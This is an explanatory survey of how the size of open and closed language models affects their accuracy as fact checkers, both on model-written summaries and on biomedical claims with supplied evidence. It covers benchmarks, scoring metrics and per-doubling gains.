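# Model size and fact-checking accuracy: open and closed language models on summaries and medical claims

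## What a fact checker does and how its accuracy is measured

Automated fact checking uses software to decide whether a statement is true, or whether a given document supports it. The software is now usually a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text and can follow instructions in plain English. It can also be a much smaller classifier that only returns verdicts. Much of the text these programs check comes from other language models, which write fluent sentences that are sometimes false.

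The size of a fact checker matters because even a short text can require many checks. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small checker of the same name, reports that biographies of 110 to 150 words each contain 26 to 41 separate facts. Comparing every fact with five documents therefore takes 130 to 205 checks per biography. Few people would pay to run the most capable model 200 times to check one paragraph, so it is useful to know how much less accurate a cheaper model is.

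A fact checker takes a claim, usually one sentence, and in most cases a document, and returns a verdict. *MiniCheck* writes this as a function M(D, c), which equals 1 if document D supports claim c and 0 if it does not. With several documents, one that supports the claim is enough. Often a classifier produces a score, and a threshold, commonly 0.5, turns the score into yes or no. Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*, got a similar score from general-purpose models by asking whether a statement was factual and dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

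A claim is "unsupported" if the document contradicts it or doesn't settle it. Biomedical work tends to label these cases separately. *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses three labels: support, contradict and not enough information. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines the last two into one, as *MiniCheck* does. The choice affects the score, because a checker that labels an unsettled claim as contradicted is marked wrong only when there are three labels.

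*MiniCheck* includes an example from summarization. In a broadcast transcript, one speaker predicts that airlines will blame weather and labor problems and claim that both are beyond their control. Another speaker accepts the excuse about weather but rejects the one about labor. According to a model's one-sentence summary, experts disagree with the airlines about both. The transcript supports three of the four facts in that sentence but not the fourth, that experts dispute the point about weather, so the verdict on the whole sentence is "unsupported".

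The medical example, from Jin and colleagues, is the claim that the drug aprotinin reduces blood loss during liver transplantation better than epsilon-aminocaproic acid does. The article supplied with the claim contradicts it, reporting the lowest blood loss with epsilon-aminocaproic acid. But a language model had written the claim from a different article, which was meant to support it. "Supported" and "contradicted" can both be correct verdicts, because each applies to the claim paired with a particular document. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, made this a design principle of SciFact, their set of 1,409 expert-written scientific claims. They label pairs of claims and abstracts because, they argue, deciding whether a scientific claim is true outright would take a systematic review by a team of experts.

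### Where the evidence comes from

With *supplied evidence*, the checker receives the claim and the right document, and only has to compare them. Checking a summary against the article it summarizes always works this way. With *retrieved evidence*, the system must first search a collection or the web, and it can fail by finding the wrong passage or none. With *no evidence*, the checker sees the claim alone and relies on what it learned in training. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) points out that the no-evidence task tests whether the claim is correct, while the other two settings test whether it is faithful to a text.

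A fact checker can be right about whether a claim is true but wrong about whether the supplied evidence settles it. Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, describes a SciFact item that reads "Statins increase blood cholesterol" and has no evidence attached. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered that the claim was refuted, which is medically correct because statins lower cholesterol. A small open model that Kumar had trained for the task withheld judgment. The small model's answer matched the reference label, and GPT-4o's counted as an error. The scoring would have been reversed if the test had measured truth. Some developers therefore state the rule explicitly, as in the biomedical judge prompt in *Tracing the Cascade* (2026), which instructs the model to use only the evidence and not its training knowledge.

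Guan and colleagues tested the same two models in all three settings. One was FLAN-T5, an open Google model with 11 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size). The other was the early-2023 version of ChatGPT. The claims came from FEVER, a set built on Wikipedia, and FM2, a harder set written by players of a game who were trying to fool each other.

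| Evidence in the prompt | FLAN-T5, FEVER | ChatGPT, FEVER | FLAN-T5, FM2 | ChatGPT, FM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 82.0% | 59.5% | 66.7% |
| Ten retrieved passages | 93.8% | 92.8% | 82.0% | 79.1% |
| The correct passage only | 93.3% | 94.4% | 87.3% | 88.5% |
| Ten random passages | 64.8% | 61.5% | 56.7% | 55.9% |

ChatGPT led by more than seven points when working from memory and by about one point when given the correct passage, but it fell slightly behind when it had to sort through search results. Which of the two models is the better checker therefore depends on the setting. Both did worse with random passages than with no passage at all.

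The value of size probably varies in the same way. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models to list real scholarly references from memory and found that quality rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, from 1 billion to 405 billion. When a document is supplied, the model has less to recall. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a study of question answering, adding a passage with the answer multiplied accuracy by 2.4 for the smallest model and 1.9 for the largest on one question set. *ClaimCheck* (2025), a system that searches the web before judging a claim, scored 76.4% with a 4-billion-parameter model and 76.0% with a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. This is one result from one pipeline, whose designers emphasized good search.

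### Judging a claim and writing one

Researchers first treated fact checking as textual entailment, the older problem of deciding whether one passage follows from another, and trained classifiers of well under a billion parameters to do it. The baseline that Wadden and colleagues built in 2020 used a word-matching search to find abstracts, one small language model to pick out the relevant sentences, and another to label them. By 2023 researchers were prompting general-purpose models to check claims directly. On FEVER with retrieved passages, Guan and colleagues measured 82% accuracy for an entailment classifier and between 92% and 94% for three prompted models. In 2024 a small trained checker, the 770-million-parameter version of MiniCheck, matched GPT-4, a leading closed model of the time.

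A model that writes inaccurate text can still be good at judging accuracy. Guan and colleagues had four models complete sentences and write short paragraphs about Wikipedia subjects, then paid people to check every sentence. FLAN-T5 produced the least accurate text. Only 33% of its completed sentences were factual, compared with 90% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and all 25 of its paragraphs contained errors. The researchers then had the models check all this output with the help of retrieved passages. FLAN-T5's scores agreed best with the human ratings, with a correlation of 0.75 on the completed sentences, compared with 0.68 for ChatGPT and 0.61 for GPT-3.5.

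The likely explanation is that writing from memory draws on stored facts, while checking text against a passage is mostly careful reading. The table above fits this explanation, since FLAN-T5's advantage disappeared without the passages. The ranking is less trustworthy, partly because ChatGPT's service did not expose probabilities. The researchers had to score its answers as yes or no, which lowers its correlation. FLAN-T5 also did worse on sentences that the larger models had written, a weakness in a tool meant to check other models.

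Larger models still did better on some tests. Within the FLAN-T5 family, going from 780 million to 11 billion parameters raised the correlation from 0.86 to 0.90 on FEVER and from 0.62 to 0.69 on FM2, but left it about the same on the completed sentences. All of these models are long out of date, but the 2023 result is still a warning that how well a model writes is poor evidence of how well it checks facts.

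### Scoring a checker

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the reference labels. It misleads whenever one label is much more common than the other. The alternatives start from counts made separately for each label. For the label "unsupported", a true positive (TP) is an unsupported claim that the checker calls unsupported, a false positive (FP) is a supported claim that it wrongly calls unsupported, and a false negative (FN) is an unsupported claim that it misses. Then

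$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of the checker's alarms that are real, and recall is the share of real problems that it catches. F1, their harmonic mean, is high only when both are. The same formulas apply to the label "supported", and two common summary scores average over the labels:

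$$\text{macro } F_1 = \frac{F_1^{\text{supported}} + F_1^{\text{unsupported}}}{2}, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{recall}^{\text{supported}} + \text{recall}^{\text{unsupported}}}{2}$$

If 20 of 100 claims are unsupported, a checker that labels every claim supported is right 80 times, so its accuracy is 80%. Its recall is 100% on supported claims and 0% on unsupported ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. Its F1 is 160/180, or 0.89, on the supported label and zero by convention on the unsupported label, so its macro F1 is 0.44. A second checker that catches 15 of the 20 unsupported claims but wrongly rejects 12 of the 80 supported ones has an accuracy of 83%, only slightly higher, but a balanced accuracy of 80%.

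| Checker | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1, supported | F1, unsupported | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything supported | 80% | 50% | 0.89 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Catches 15 of 20, wrongly rejects 12 of 80 | 83% | 80% | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Accuracy barely separates a useful tool from a rubber stamp, and F1 on the supported label does not separate them at all.

A checker that always gives the same answer can score well on real data too. SummEval, one of the sets of news summaries that Guan and colleagues used, has 719 factual summaries out of 798, so always answering "yes" would score 90%. FLAN-T5 and ChatGPT both scored about 92%. On XSumFaith, another set of news summaries, 793 of 853 are unfactual, so always answering "no" would score 93%, well above the two models' 78% and 76%. In Kumar's results, GPT-5 reached 50% accuracy on HealthVer, a set of health claims paired with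 evidence and sorted into three labels, but its macro F1 was only 0.42. It correctly labeled just 9% of the supported claims and labeled far too many claims undecided.

Macro F1 and balanced accuracy also aren't interchangeable, because macro F1 depends on precision, which varies with how common each label is. If the working checker kept the same two recall rates on a set with equal numbers of both labels, its macro F1 would rise from 0.76 to 0.80, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 80%. A difference of a few points in macro F1 between two benchmarks may therefore come from the label mix. Seo and colleagues report macro F1, and sampled equal numbers of both labels before they corrected and filtered their data.

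### Measuring size

An "8B" model has eight billion parameters. A *dense* model uses all of its parameters to process every token (a word or piece of a word), so the parameter count describes both its size and how much work it does. Many recent open models, whose parameters anyone can download, are instead *mixtures of experts*. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) explains that such a model replaces one block in each layer with many parallel blocks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and passes the token only to the few with the highest scores. The active parameter count, the number used for any one token, is therefore smaller than the total.

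A model's total and active parameter counts can differ widely. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B with 117 billion total parameters and 5.1 billion active, and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active. GPT-OSS 120B is about four times the size of MedGemma 27B, Google's dense medical model, by total parameters, but about one-fifth its size by active parameters. A chart of accuracy against model size can therefore look different depending on which count it uses.

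Whether to use the active or total parameter count depends on the question. The arithmetic needed per token depends on the active count, according to *Inference economics of language models* (2025), though the hardware still has to store all the parameters. Knowledge seems to track the total more closely. Smith and colleagues found that mixtures of experts followed the general trend in factual recall when plotted by total parameters, although they did worse than dense models with the same total. Checking a claim against a supplied document relies less on recalled knowledge, so neither count is an obvious choice, and a careful study reports both.

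Closed models, which users can reach only through the owner's service, usually have no published parameter count. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, notes that when a closed model beats an open one, outsiders can't tell whether the cause is better methods, better data or larger size. Nikolić tried to estimate the missing counts by testing how well models continue famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*, which larger models memorize better. The method yields minimum sizes, such as 111 billion parameters for GPT-4o and 433 billion for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On 16 open mixture-of-experts models with known totals, the minimum never exceeded the true size, but ranged from 11% to 86% of that size. These minimums are too loose to place closed models on a size axis, so closed models can serve only as a performance target for open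 ones.

Even among open models with known parameter counts, the effect of size is hard to separate from other differences between makers. *Beyond Questions* (2026), which measured how much models know, gave Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion total parameters, a score of 0.12 and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 a score of 0.20. Smith and colleagues found gaps of up to 0.23, on a scale from 0 to 1, between models with the same number of parameters. In their data, size and topic popularity together explained 60% of the variation across four model families and between 74% and 94% within single families. The single-family figures are rough because each family had only three to six models.

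A fair test of size therefore compares models from one maker and one generation, which share most of their training data and methods. Such pairs can be hard to arrange. Nananukul and Kejriwal set out to pair a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers. DeepSeek's two models came out in the same month and belong to the same series. But Meta's are Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model from July 2024, and Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from April 2025, so any difference in accuracy between them also reflects nine months of progress and a change of design.

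## Accuracy by model size on summaries and other supplied documents

Meta's Llama 3 models allow a nearly fair comparison by size, which most model families do not. Seo and colleagues gave the same instructions, documents and claims to three of them, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All three are dense, so a single number describes the size of each. Accuracy rose steeply between 8 and 70 billion parameters. Between 70 and 405 billion, it rose about half as fast on some kinds of claim and not at all on others.

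### LLM-AggreFact and ClearFacts

Most of the claims came from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that *MiniCheck* introduced in 2024. It originally combined ten existing datasets, and the maintainers added an eleventh, RAGTruth, when they opened a public leaderboard (LLM-AggreFact, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*). Each item consists of a document, a claim and a human verdict. Nobody inserted errors deliberately, and language models wrote most of the claims. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) counted 29,320 claims in the test set when they ran their commercial checker of the same name on all of it.

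| Dataset | What the claims are | Claims | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries of several sentences | 558 | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 49% |
| TofuEval-MediaS | Summaries of broadcast interviews | 726 | 24% |
| TofuEval-MeetB | Summaries of meetings | 772 | 19% |
| ClaimVerify | Sentences from answers to questions | 1,088 | 27% |
| LFQA | Sentences from answers to questions | 1,911 | 41% |
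| ExpertQA | Sentences from answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 20% |
| RAGTruth | Text that models wrote from supplied documents | 16,371 | 8% |
| Reveal | Steps in chains of reasoning | 1,710 | 77% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from model answers | 1,566 | 76% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences, checked against their cited sources | 358 | 69% |

The leaderboard computes balanced accuracy on each dataset and averages the eleven results without weights, so WiCE, with 358 claims, counts as much as RAGTruth, with more than 16,000. Half of the AggreFact-CNN score depends on its 57 unsupported claims, and missing one more of them lowers that score by nearly one percentage point.

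Seo and colleagues aimed to sample 100 claims from each of the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact, 100 from SciFact, and 300 each from HoVer and CoverBench. HoVer's claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. CoverBench draws on nine datasets whose evidence includes financial tables and structured data. The researchers then corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous items, which left about 1,590 claims, about 980 of them from LLM-AggreFact. They called the resulting dataset ClearFacts.

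Before that, a language model discarded claims that nobody could verify as written, such as "The band will be inducted anyway." In a separate trial on 100 claims per dataset, this filter kept 94 from Reveal but only 29 from each TofuEval set and 15 from RAGTruth. The summary sentences in ClearFacts are therefore unusually self-contained. Real summaries contain many pronouns such as "he" and "it", and the scores below are weak evidence of how well models of different sizes handle them.

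### What each doubling buys

All the scores in this table are macro F1, from models that received instructions but no worked examples (*zero-shot* prompting). The last two columns divide the gain by the number of times the parameter count doubled:

$$g = \frac{F_{\text{large}} - F_{\text{small}}}{\log_2\left(N_{\text{large}}/N_{\text{small}}\right)}$$

F is the macro F1 score and N is the number of parameters. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters takes 3.13 doublings, and going from 70 to 405 billion takes 2.53.

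| Part of ClearFacts | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Llama 405B | Gain per doubling, 8B to 70B | Gain per doubling, 70B to 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact datasets | 63.7 | 77.7 | 83.7 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| CoverBench | 60.1 | 72.2 | 77.0 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| HoVer | 67.8 | 78.1 | 77.6 | 3.3 | −0.2 |
| SciFact | 86.0 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

The 8-billion-parameter model scored 14 points lower than the 70-billion-parameter model on the LLM-AggreFact datasets, even though the supplied documents contained all the information needed. Accuracy in checking claims against a supplied document therefore also improves with model size, at least in this range.

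Some of the later slowdown occurred because fewer errors remained to fix. On the LLM-AggreFact datasets, each doubling in model size closed about 14% of the remaining distance to a perfect score up to 70 billion parameters and about 12% beyond that, so progress was nearly steady by this measure. CoverBench slowed more, from 11% to 7%, and gains stopped on HoVer and SciFact. SciFact scores were already at 93, which left little room for improvement. On HoVer, the Llama models scored 78 while OpenAI's o1, a closed model that reasons at length before it answers, reached 84.6, so a ceiling in the data does not explain why the Llama models stopped improving there.

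The 70-billion-parameter model is Llama 3.3, while the smaller and larger models are from the earlier Llama 3.1 release. Having a newer model in the middle makes the first gain look larger and the second smaller, so the gains may shrink less with size than the table suggests. Without the middle model, the average gain per doubling in size is 3.5 points on the LLM-AggreFact datasets, 3.0 on CoverBench, 1.7 on HoVer and 1.3 on SciFact. These are the study's cleanest estimates of the effect of size, although comparing only two models can't show at what size the gains start to shrink.

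The results may also be biased in favor of the largest model, Llama 405B. The researchers used disagreements between the original labels and four models, including Llama 405B, to choose which labels to re-examine. The effect looks small, since Llama 405B's lead over the 70-billion-parameter model on the LLM-AggreFact datasets was 5.7 points before the corrections and 6.0 after.

The scores above come from the paper's appendix, which disagrees with a table in the main text. The table covers runs with worked examples in the prompt, and its scores on three of the four groups are roughly three to seven points lower than the appendix's scores for the same runs. The paper does not explain the difference. The appendix seems the safer source because its four zero-shot scores for Llama 70B, weighted by the number of claims, average 77.8, close to the overall score of 78.1 that the paper reports.

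### Summaries compared with other text

Within LLM-AggreFact, the smallest model was least accurate on the summaries. The next table adds two closed models and another open one, Qwen2.5 32B from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Dataset | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Llama 405B | Qwen2.5 32B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 48.5 | 66.7 | 77.7 | 66.7 | 71.4 | 79.4 |
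| AggreFact-XSum | 50.3 | 66.7 | 75.6 | 69.4 | 80.2 | 78.1 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | 56.7 | 72.6 | 78.7 | 83.2 | 80.4 | 91.2 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | 70.4 | 84.7 | 87.8 | 86.3 | 85.6 | 86.3 |
| *Mean of the four summary sets* | 56.5 | 72.7 | 80.0 | 76.4 | 79.4 | 83.8 |
| ClaimVerify | 68.4 | 73.3 | 85.6 | 78.8 | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| ExpertQA | 55.9 | 72.5 | 77.9 | 75.7 | 78.8 | 83.0 |
| WiCE | 53.9 | 77.1 | 78.3 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 91.1 |
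| Reveal | 86.0 | 89.8 | 92.2 | 93.3 | 96.6 | 92.2 |

On news summaries, the 8-billion-parameter model did little better than chance. It scored a macro F1 of 48.5 on AggreFact-CNN and 50.3 on AggreFact-XSum, where flipping a coin would score about 47 and 50, given the mix of labels in these samples. Averaged over the four summary sets, the Llama models gained 5.2 points per doubling in size up to 70 billion parameters and 2.9 after that. On the other seven datasets they gained 4.6 and 2.4, so size helped slightly more on summaries, but the difference is too small to treat them as a special case.

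Reveal is the exception. The smallest Llama already scored 86.0 on it, and a fifty-fold increase in size added only six points. Reveal's claims are single reasoning steps that stay close to the wording of the evidence. In the filtering trial, the researchers' overlap check removed 26 of the 94 verifiable Reveal claims for repeating the document too closely, but none from the four summary sets. A small model can apparently match a sentence to a passage that says nearly the same thing, but it struggles when a summary compresses a long article and gets one detail wrong.

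The scores for single datasets are too noisy to support much more than that. After filtering, each holds between 83 and 93 claims. For a checker that is right 80% of the time, a sample of 90 gives a 95% margin of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{90}} \approx 0.083$$

or about eight points either way. WiCE appears to gain 23 points in the first step and one in the second, while ClaimVerify appears to gain five and then twelve, and chance could account for much of that contrast. Pooling the four summary sets gives 350 claims and a margin of four to five points. The 16-point step from 8 to 70 billion parameters is then well beyond doubt, and the seven-point step to 405 billion is probably real. On HoVer and CoverBench, with 281 and 238 claims, the sample cannot separate the two larger models.

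### Other families and closed models

Qwen2.5 32B has less than half the parameters of Llama 70B, but it scored 4.1 points higher on both the LLM-AggreFact datasets and CoverBench, and 0.7 higher on HoVer. It trailed by 1.2 points on SciFact. If Llama's scores rose evenly between 70 and 405 billion parameters, a Llama model would need roughly 230 billion, about seven times Qwen's size, to match Qwen on the LLM-AggreFact datasets. On the summaries, most of Qwen's lead comes from the broadcast interviews, and the two models tied on AggreFact-CNN.

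Some open models scored close to or above closed ones. Llama 405B, the largest Llama model, came within 1.3 points of GPT-4o on all four parts of ClearFacts. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best closed model as of mid-2025, scored 88.1 on the LLM-AggreFact datasets against 83.7 for Llama 405B. It also led by about four points on the summaries, but it scored lower than Llama 405B on SciFact. Anthropic's cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 80.2 on the LLM-AggreFact datasets, below Qwen2.5 32B.

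### Earlier evidence on summaries

In 2022 the benefit of size looked much smaller. Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*, compared 23 open models from six families, with between 1 and 176 billion parameters. They did not ask for verdicts, which many models of the time could not reliably give. Instead they took a news article d with two summaries, one accurate and one not, and measured how much the article raised the model's probability for each word of a summary s of T tokens:

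$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log P(s_t \mid d, s_{<t}) - \log P(s_t \mid s_{<t})\Big]$$

A model was right if it gave the accurate summary the higher score. Subtracting the second term keeps a summary from scoring higher just because it is likely English text, and dividing by T removes the advantage of short summaries.

On 3,124 pairs from XSum, accuracy generally rose slightly with size within a model family, except in T0, whose 11-billion-parameter model scored below its 3-billion one. The largest BLOOM model (176 billion parameters) chose the accurate summary 72.4% of the time. The researchers also built 457 pairs from CNN and Daily Mail articles in which the inaccurate summary consisted of sentences copied from the article, which can mislead out of context. BLOOM chose the accurate summary in only 9.6% of these pairs, and models of every size strongly preferred copied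 text. The method therefore partly measured which text a model was likely to write, so the weak effect of size is poor evidence about models that give explicit verdicts.

Two years later, *MiniCheck* did prompt models for verdicts, in zero-shot tests. On the original ten datasets, GPT-3.5 averaged 69.6% balanced accuracy and GPT-4 75.3%. Mistral's mixture-of-experts model, Mistral 8x7B, averaged 67.3% and its flagship, Mistral Large, 73.4%. Each company's stronger model scored about six points higher. Mistral Large's lead was eleven points on XSum's one-sentence summaries but only three on AggreFact-CNN, where it scored just 58.4%.

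### Comparisons from 2026

By November 2026, *decision models*, which answer closed questions with a probability and write no text, led the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. Bespoke Labs offers one in two sizes. Hobbs and Hinson list nimble-v4, with 9 billion parameters, at 77.8% and nimble-v4-max, with 27 billion, at 79.5%. The gain is about one point per doubling in size, far less than Llama's gain over a similar range.

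The extra parameters barely changed accuracy on news summaries, which went from 67.8% to 67.6% on AggreFact-CNN and from 78.5% to 78.6% on AggreFact-XSum. The two TofuEval sets improved by 0.8 and 2.7 points. More than half of the total gain came from two sets of answers to questions, LFQA (6.3 points) and ClaimVerify (4.5 points). Hobbs and Hinson report a 95% interval about two points wide for their own system's average, so even the overall difference between the two models is not large compared with the noise. The comparison is also between specialized products, and ordinary chat models of 9 and 27 billion parameters could differ more.

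Small models have improved a great deal in absolute terms. Without RAGTruth, the 2024 and 2026 averages cover the same ten datasets. On those, the 9-billion-parameter nimble model averages nearly 77%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 in *MiniCheck*'s tests. Scores across the field are also clustering near 80%, partly because the benchmark leaves little room for higher scores. On ExpertQA, for example, all the leading systems score between 59% and 61%, which may be due to the dataset's labels as much as the models.

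Current frontier models are only slightly ahead on average, if at all. Hobbs and Hinson tested an unnamed one on a sample of 2,992 claims. It scored 79.6%, against 78.7% and 77.8% for two commercial decision models on the same claims. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from the benchmark's development set. It scored 73.8%, with a 95% interval from 68.8% to 78.8%. This sample was probably hard, since the decision model Jev scored 73.3% on it and 78.7% on the full test set.

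A frontier model may still be worth its price for long news articles. On AggreFact-CNN, the unnamed model scored 75.0%, while the six systems with the highest published averages scored between 64% and 68%. Each of these scores is uncertain by six or seven points because the dataset has only 57 unsupported summaries. One of the two decision models that Hobbs and Hinson tested caught 21 of them. Their own system, which combines both decision models with the frontier model, caught 33. It correctly judged 15 claims in the dataset that this decision model got wrong, and eight of those depended on reading a summary one sentence at a time. Typical errors were two sides swapped, or a wrong time or quantity.

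*Halluverse-M^3* (2026) compared open models of 7 billion parameters and up with closed ones in several languages and found that the closed models' lead was wider on summaries than on question answering, which supports the idea that summaries favor the strongest models. The gap can be even wider on specialized documents. In *K-FinHallu* (2026), a test using Korean financial documents, Qwen3 32B reached an F1 of 0.732, level with GPT-4o, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.860. Within the Qwen3 family, accuracy on a three-label version of the task rose from 68.8% at 8 billion parameters to 74.3% at 32 billion, nearly three points per doubling. The 8-billion-parameter model correctly passed 98.6% of the faithful answers but caught only 44.6% of the hallucinated ones.

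Other recent results show less benefit from size, but they come from different set-ups. *CAAFC* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B judged claims about as well as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B. The CAAFC system fetched its evidence from Google, so the quality of the search may have mattered more than how well the models read the results. Hobbs and Hinson also describe RAIM, a panel of ten open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, whose combined verdicts came within 2.9 points of a frontier model on eight faithfulness benchmarks.

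Model size makes the least difference to detectors that read a model's internal activations as it processes a text, instead of asking it for a verdict. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) describes such detectors, built on open models. On RAGTruth, their AUC (the chance that a detector ranks a random faulty text as more suspicious than a random sound one) changed by only 2.3 points across an eighteen-fold range of model sizes. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored slightly higher than one with 8 billion, at 0.824 against 0.819. Small models' activations may therefore contain more information about unsupported text than their answers show, in which case larger models do better partly because they are better at turning that information into a verdict.

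## Accuracy by model size on biomedical claims with the evidence supplied

Very small models do badly on both biomedical claims and summaries, but accuracy stops improving at a smaller model size on biomedical claims. With the right article in the prompt, 3-billion-parameter models with no extra training for the task get about half of the verdicts right. A 70-billion-parameter model gets nearly three-quarters right, and the strongest closed models do hardly better. On summaries, by contrast, the best closed model in Seo and colleagues' tests led Llama 70B by 11 points.

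### Five datasets and three labels

Most biomedical tests keep "contradict" and "not enough information" as separate labels. "Not enough information" also covers articles on a different subject. Random guessing is right a third of the time with three labels and half the time with two, so the scores below are not directly comparable with those for summaries.

Jin and colleagues combined five datasets into a benchmark called MedFact-Bench. Each of its 14,274 items pairs a claim with a paper from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. The checker receives only the paper's title and abstract.

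| Dataset | Source of the claims | When "not enough information" is correct | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Experts wrote them about research findings | The cited evidence doesn't settle the claim | 1,243 together with HealthVer |
| HealthVer | Real questions about health | Annotators judged the evidence insufficient | (see above) |
| PubMedQA-Fact | Paper titles that ask a question | The original answer was "maybe" | 500 |
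| BioASQ-Fact | Experts' yes/no questions | Never | 3,425 |
| MedAESQA | Sentences from model-written answers to medical questions | The cited paper is neutral or irrelevant | 9,106 |

SciFact's claims are short and specific. For example, Kumar discusses the claim that male prisoners are ten times as likely as female prisoners to harm themselves. The evidence shows the reverse, with female prisoners at higher risk, so the correct label is "contradict". A checker that only looks for "ten times" will mislabel the claim.

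HealthVer's evidence is inconclusive more often than SciFact's. *VerifAI* (2026), a paper on an open-source medical search engine, explains that HealthVer's annotators chose "neutral" when the evidence was not enough to decide. Kumar found that label on 41.5% of HealthVer's pairs and 24.1% of SciFact's claims.

Jin and colleagues used a language model to turn the questions in PubMedQA and BioASQ into claims. Their demonstration of Med-V1 uses a claim of this type. A paper's title asks whether taking statins before coronary bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and the claim is that it does. The abstract supports the claim, reporting the condition in 16% of patients who took statins and 33% of those who did not. For the PubMedQA items in the benchmark, the researchers left out each abstract's conclusion, so the checker has to draw it from results like these.

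MedAESQA is the closest of the five to checking a summary, because a language model wrote the text and each sentence cites a source. One sentence lists four treatments as effective for post-traumatic stress disorder, but the cited paper discusses only two of them, and the reference label is neutral. The summary sentence about airlines was also only partly supported.

### Little gain above 70 billion parameters

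The main score on MedFact-Bench is accuracy, averaged over the five datasets with equal weight. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 0.511 and Qwen2.5 3B 0.515, which are poor results. With the label mix Kumar reports, a checker that always answered "support" would score 0.49 on SciFact, and one that always answered "not enough information" would score 0.42 on HealthVer. The large models, which included Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-5, all averaged between 0.717 and 0.736.

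Going from 3 to 70 billion parameters takes 4.54 doublings, so Llama gained between 4.5 and 5.0 points per doubling, depending on where in that range the 70-billion-parameter model falls. On the four summary sets, Llama gained 5.2 points per doubling between 8 and 70 billion. The two rates are only roughly comparable because the scoring and starting sizes differ, but they give no sign that size matters less for biomedical text up to 70 billion parameters. Beyond that size, none of the large models could have gained more than 1.9 points over Llama 70B.

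The MedFact-Bench results cannot show where accuracy levels off as models grow, because Jin and colleagues report no untuned model between 3 and 70 billion parameters. Other results on SciFact suggest that accuracy is still rising at 8 billion. In ClearFacts, Llama scored seven points higher on SciFact at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion. The rise is much steeper in results from February 2025 listed on Wizwand's *Fact-checking on SCIFact*, a web page that collects published scores. There, balanced accuracy rises from 62.2% for Llama 3 8B to 85.7% for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 53.5% to 85.6% between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The prompts may partly explain the smaller models' low scores, since a similar 8-billion-parameter Llama did much better in ClearFacts.

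Scores on individual datasets vary far more than the averages. GPT-5 scored 0.703 on MedAESQA, slightly below its overall average. In Kumar's tests, which did not let models reason, GPT-4o judged 86% of SciFact claims correctly but only 56% of HealthVer pairs, and GPT-5 did worse on both. The kind of claim a model has to check matters much more than whether a closed model beats an open one by a point or two on average.

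### Two explanations for the plateau

Models of 70 billion parameters may already read abstracts about as well as anyone could. Or some strong models may be better checkers than others, but the benchmark can't measure the difference.

Chance alone could account for much of the spread among the large models. If each model is right with probability p on every dataset, and dataset i has n_i pairs, the standard error of the average is

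$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{5}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{p(1-p)}{n_i}} \approx 0.007$$

for p = 0.73, assuming that SciFact and HealthVer split their 1,243 pairs evenly. The 95% margin is then about 1.3 points either way, compared with a spread of 1.9 points between the best and worst large models. The benchmark's size is less help than it seems, because equal weighting gives the 500 PubMedQA claims as much influence as the 9,106 from MedAESQA. All the models judged the same pairs, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than this margin implies, but an advantage of one point would still be hard to detect.

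Some evidence suggests that the yes/no questions in BioASQ, a yearly contest, no longer challenge the best systems. The official results in BioASQ's *Task 13b* include two submissions that answered every yes/no question in the first test batch correctly. However, the batch was small, and the contest supplies systems with the relevant material for each question.

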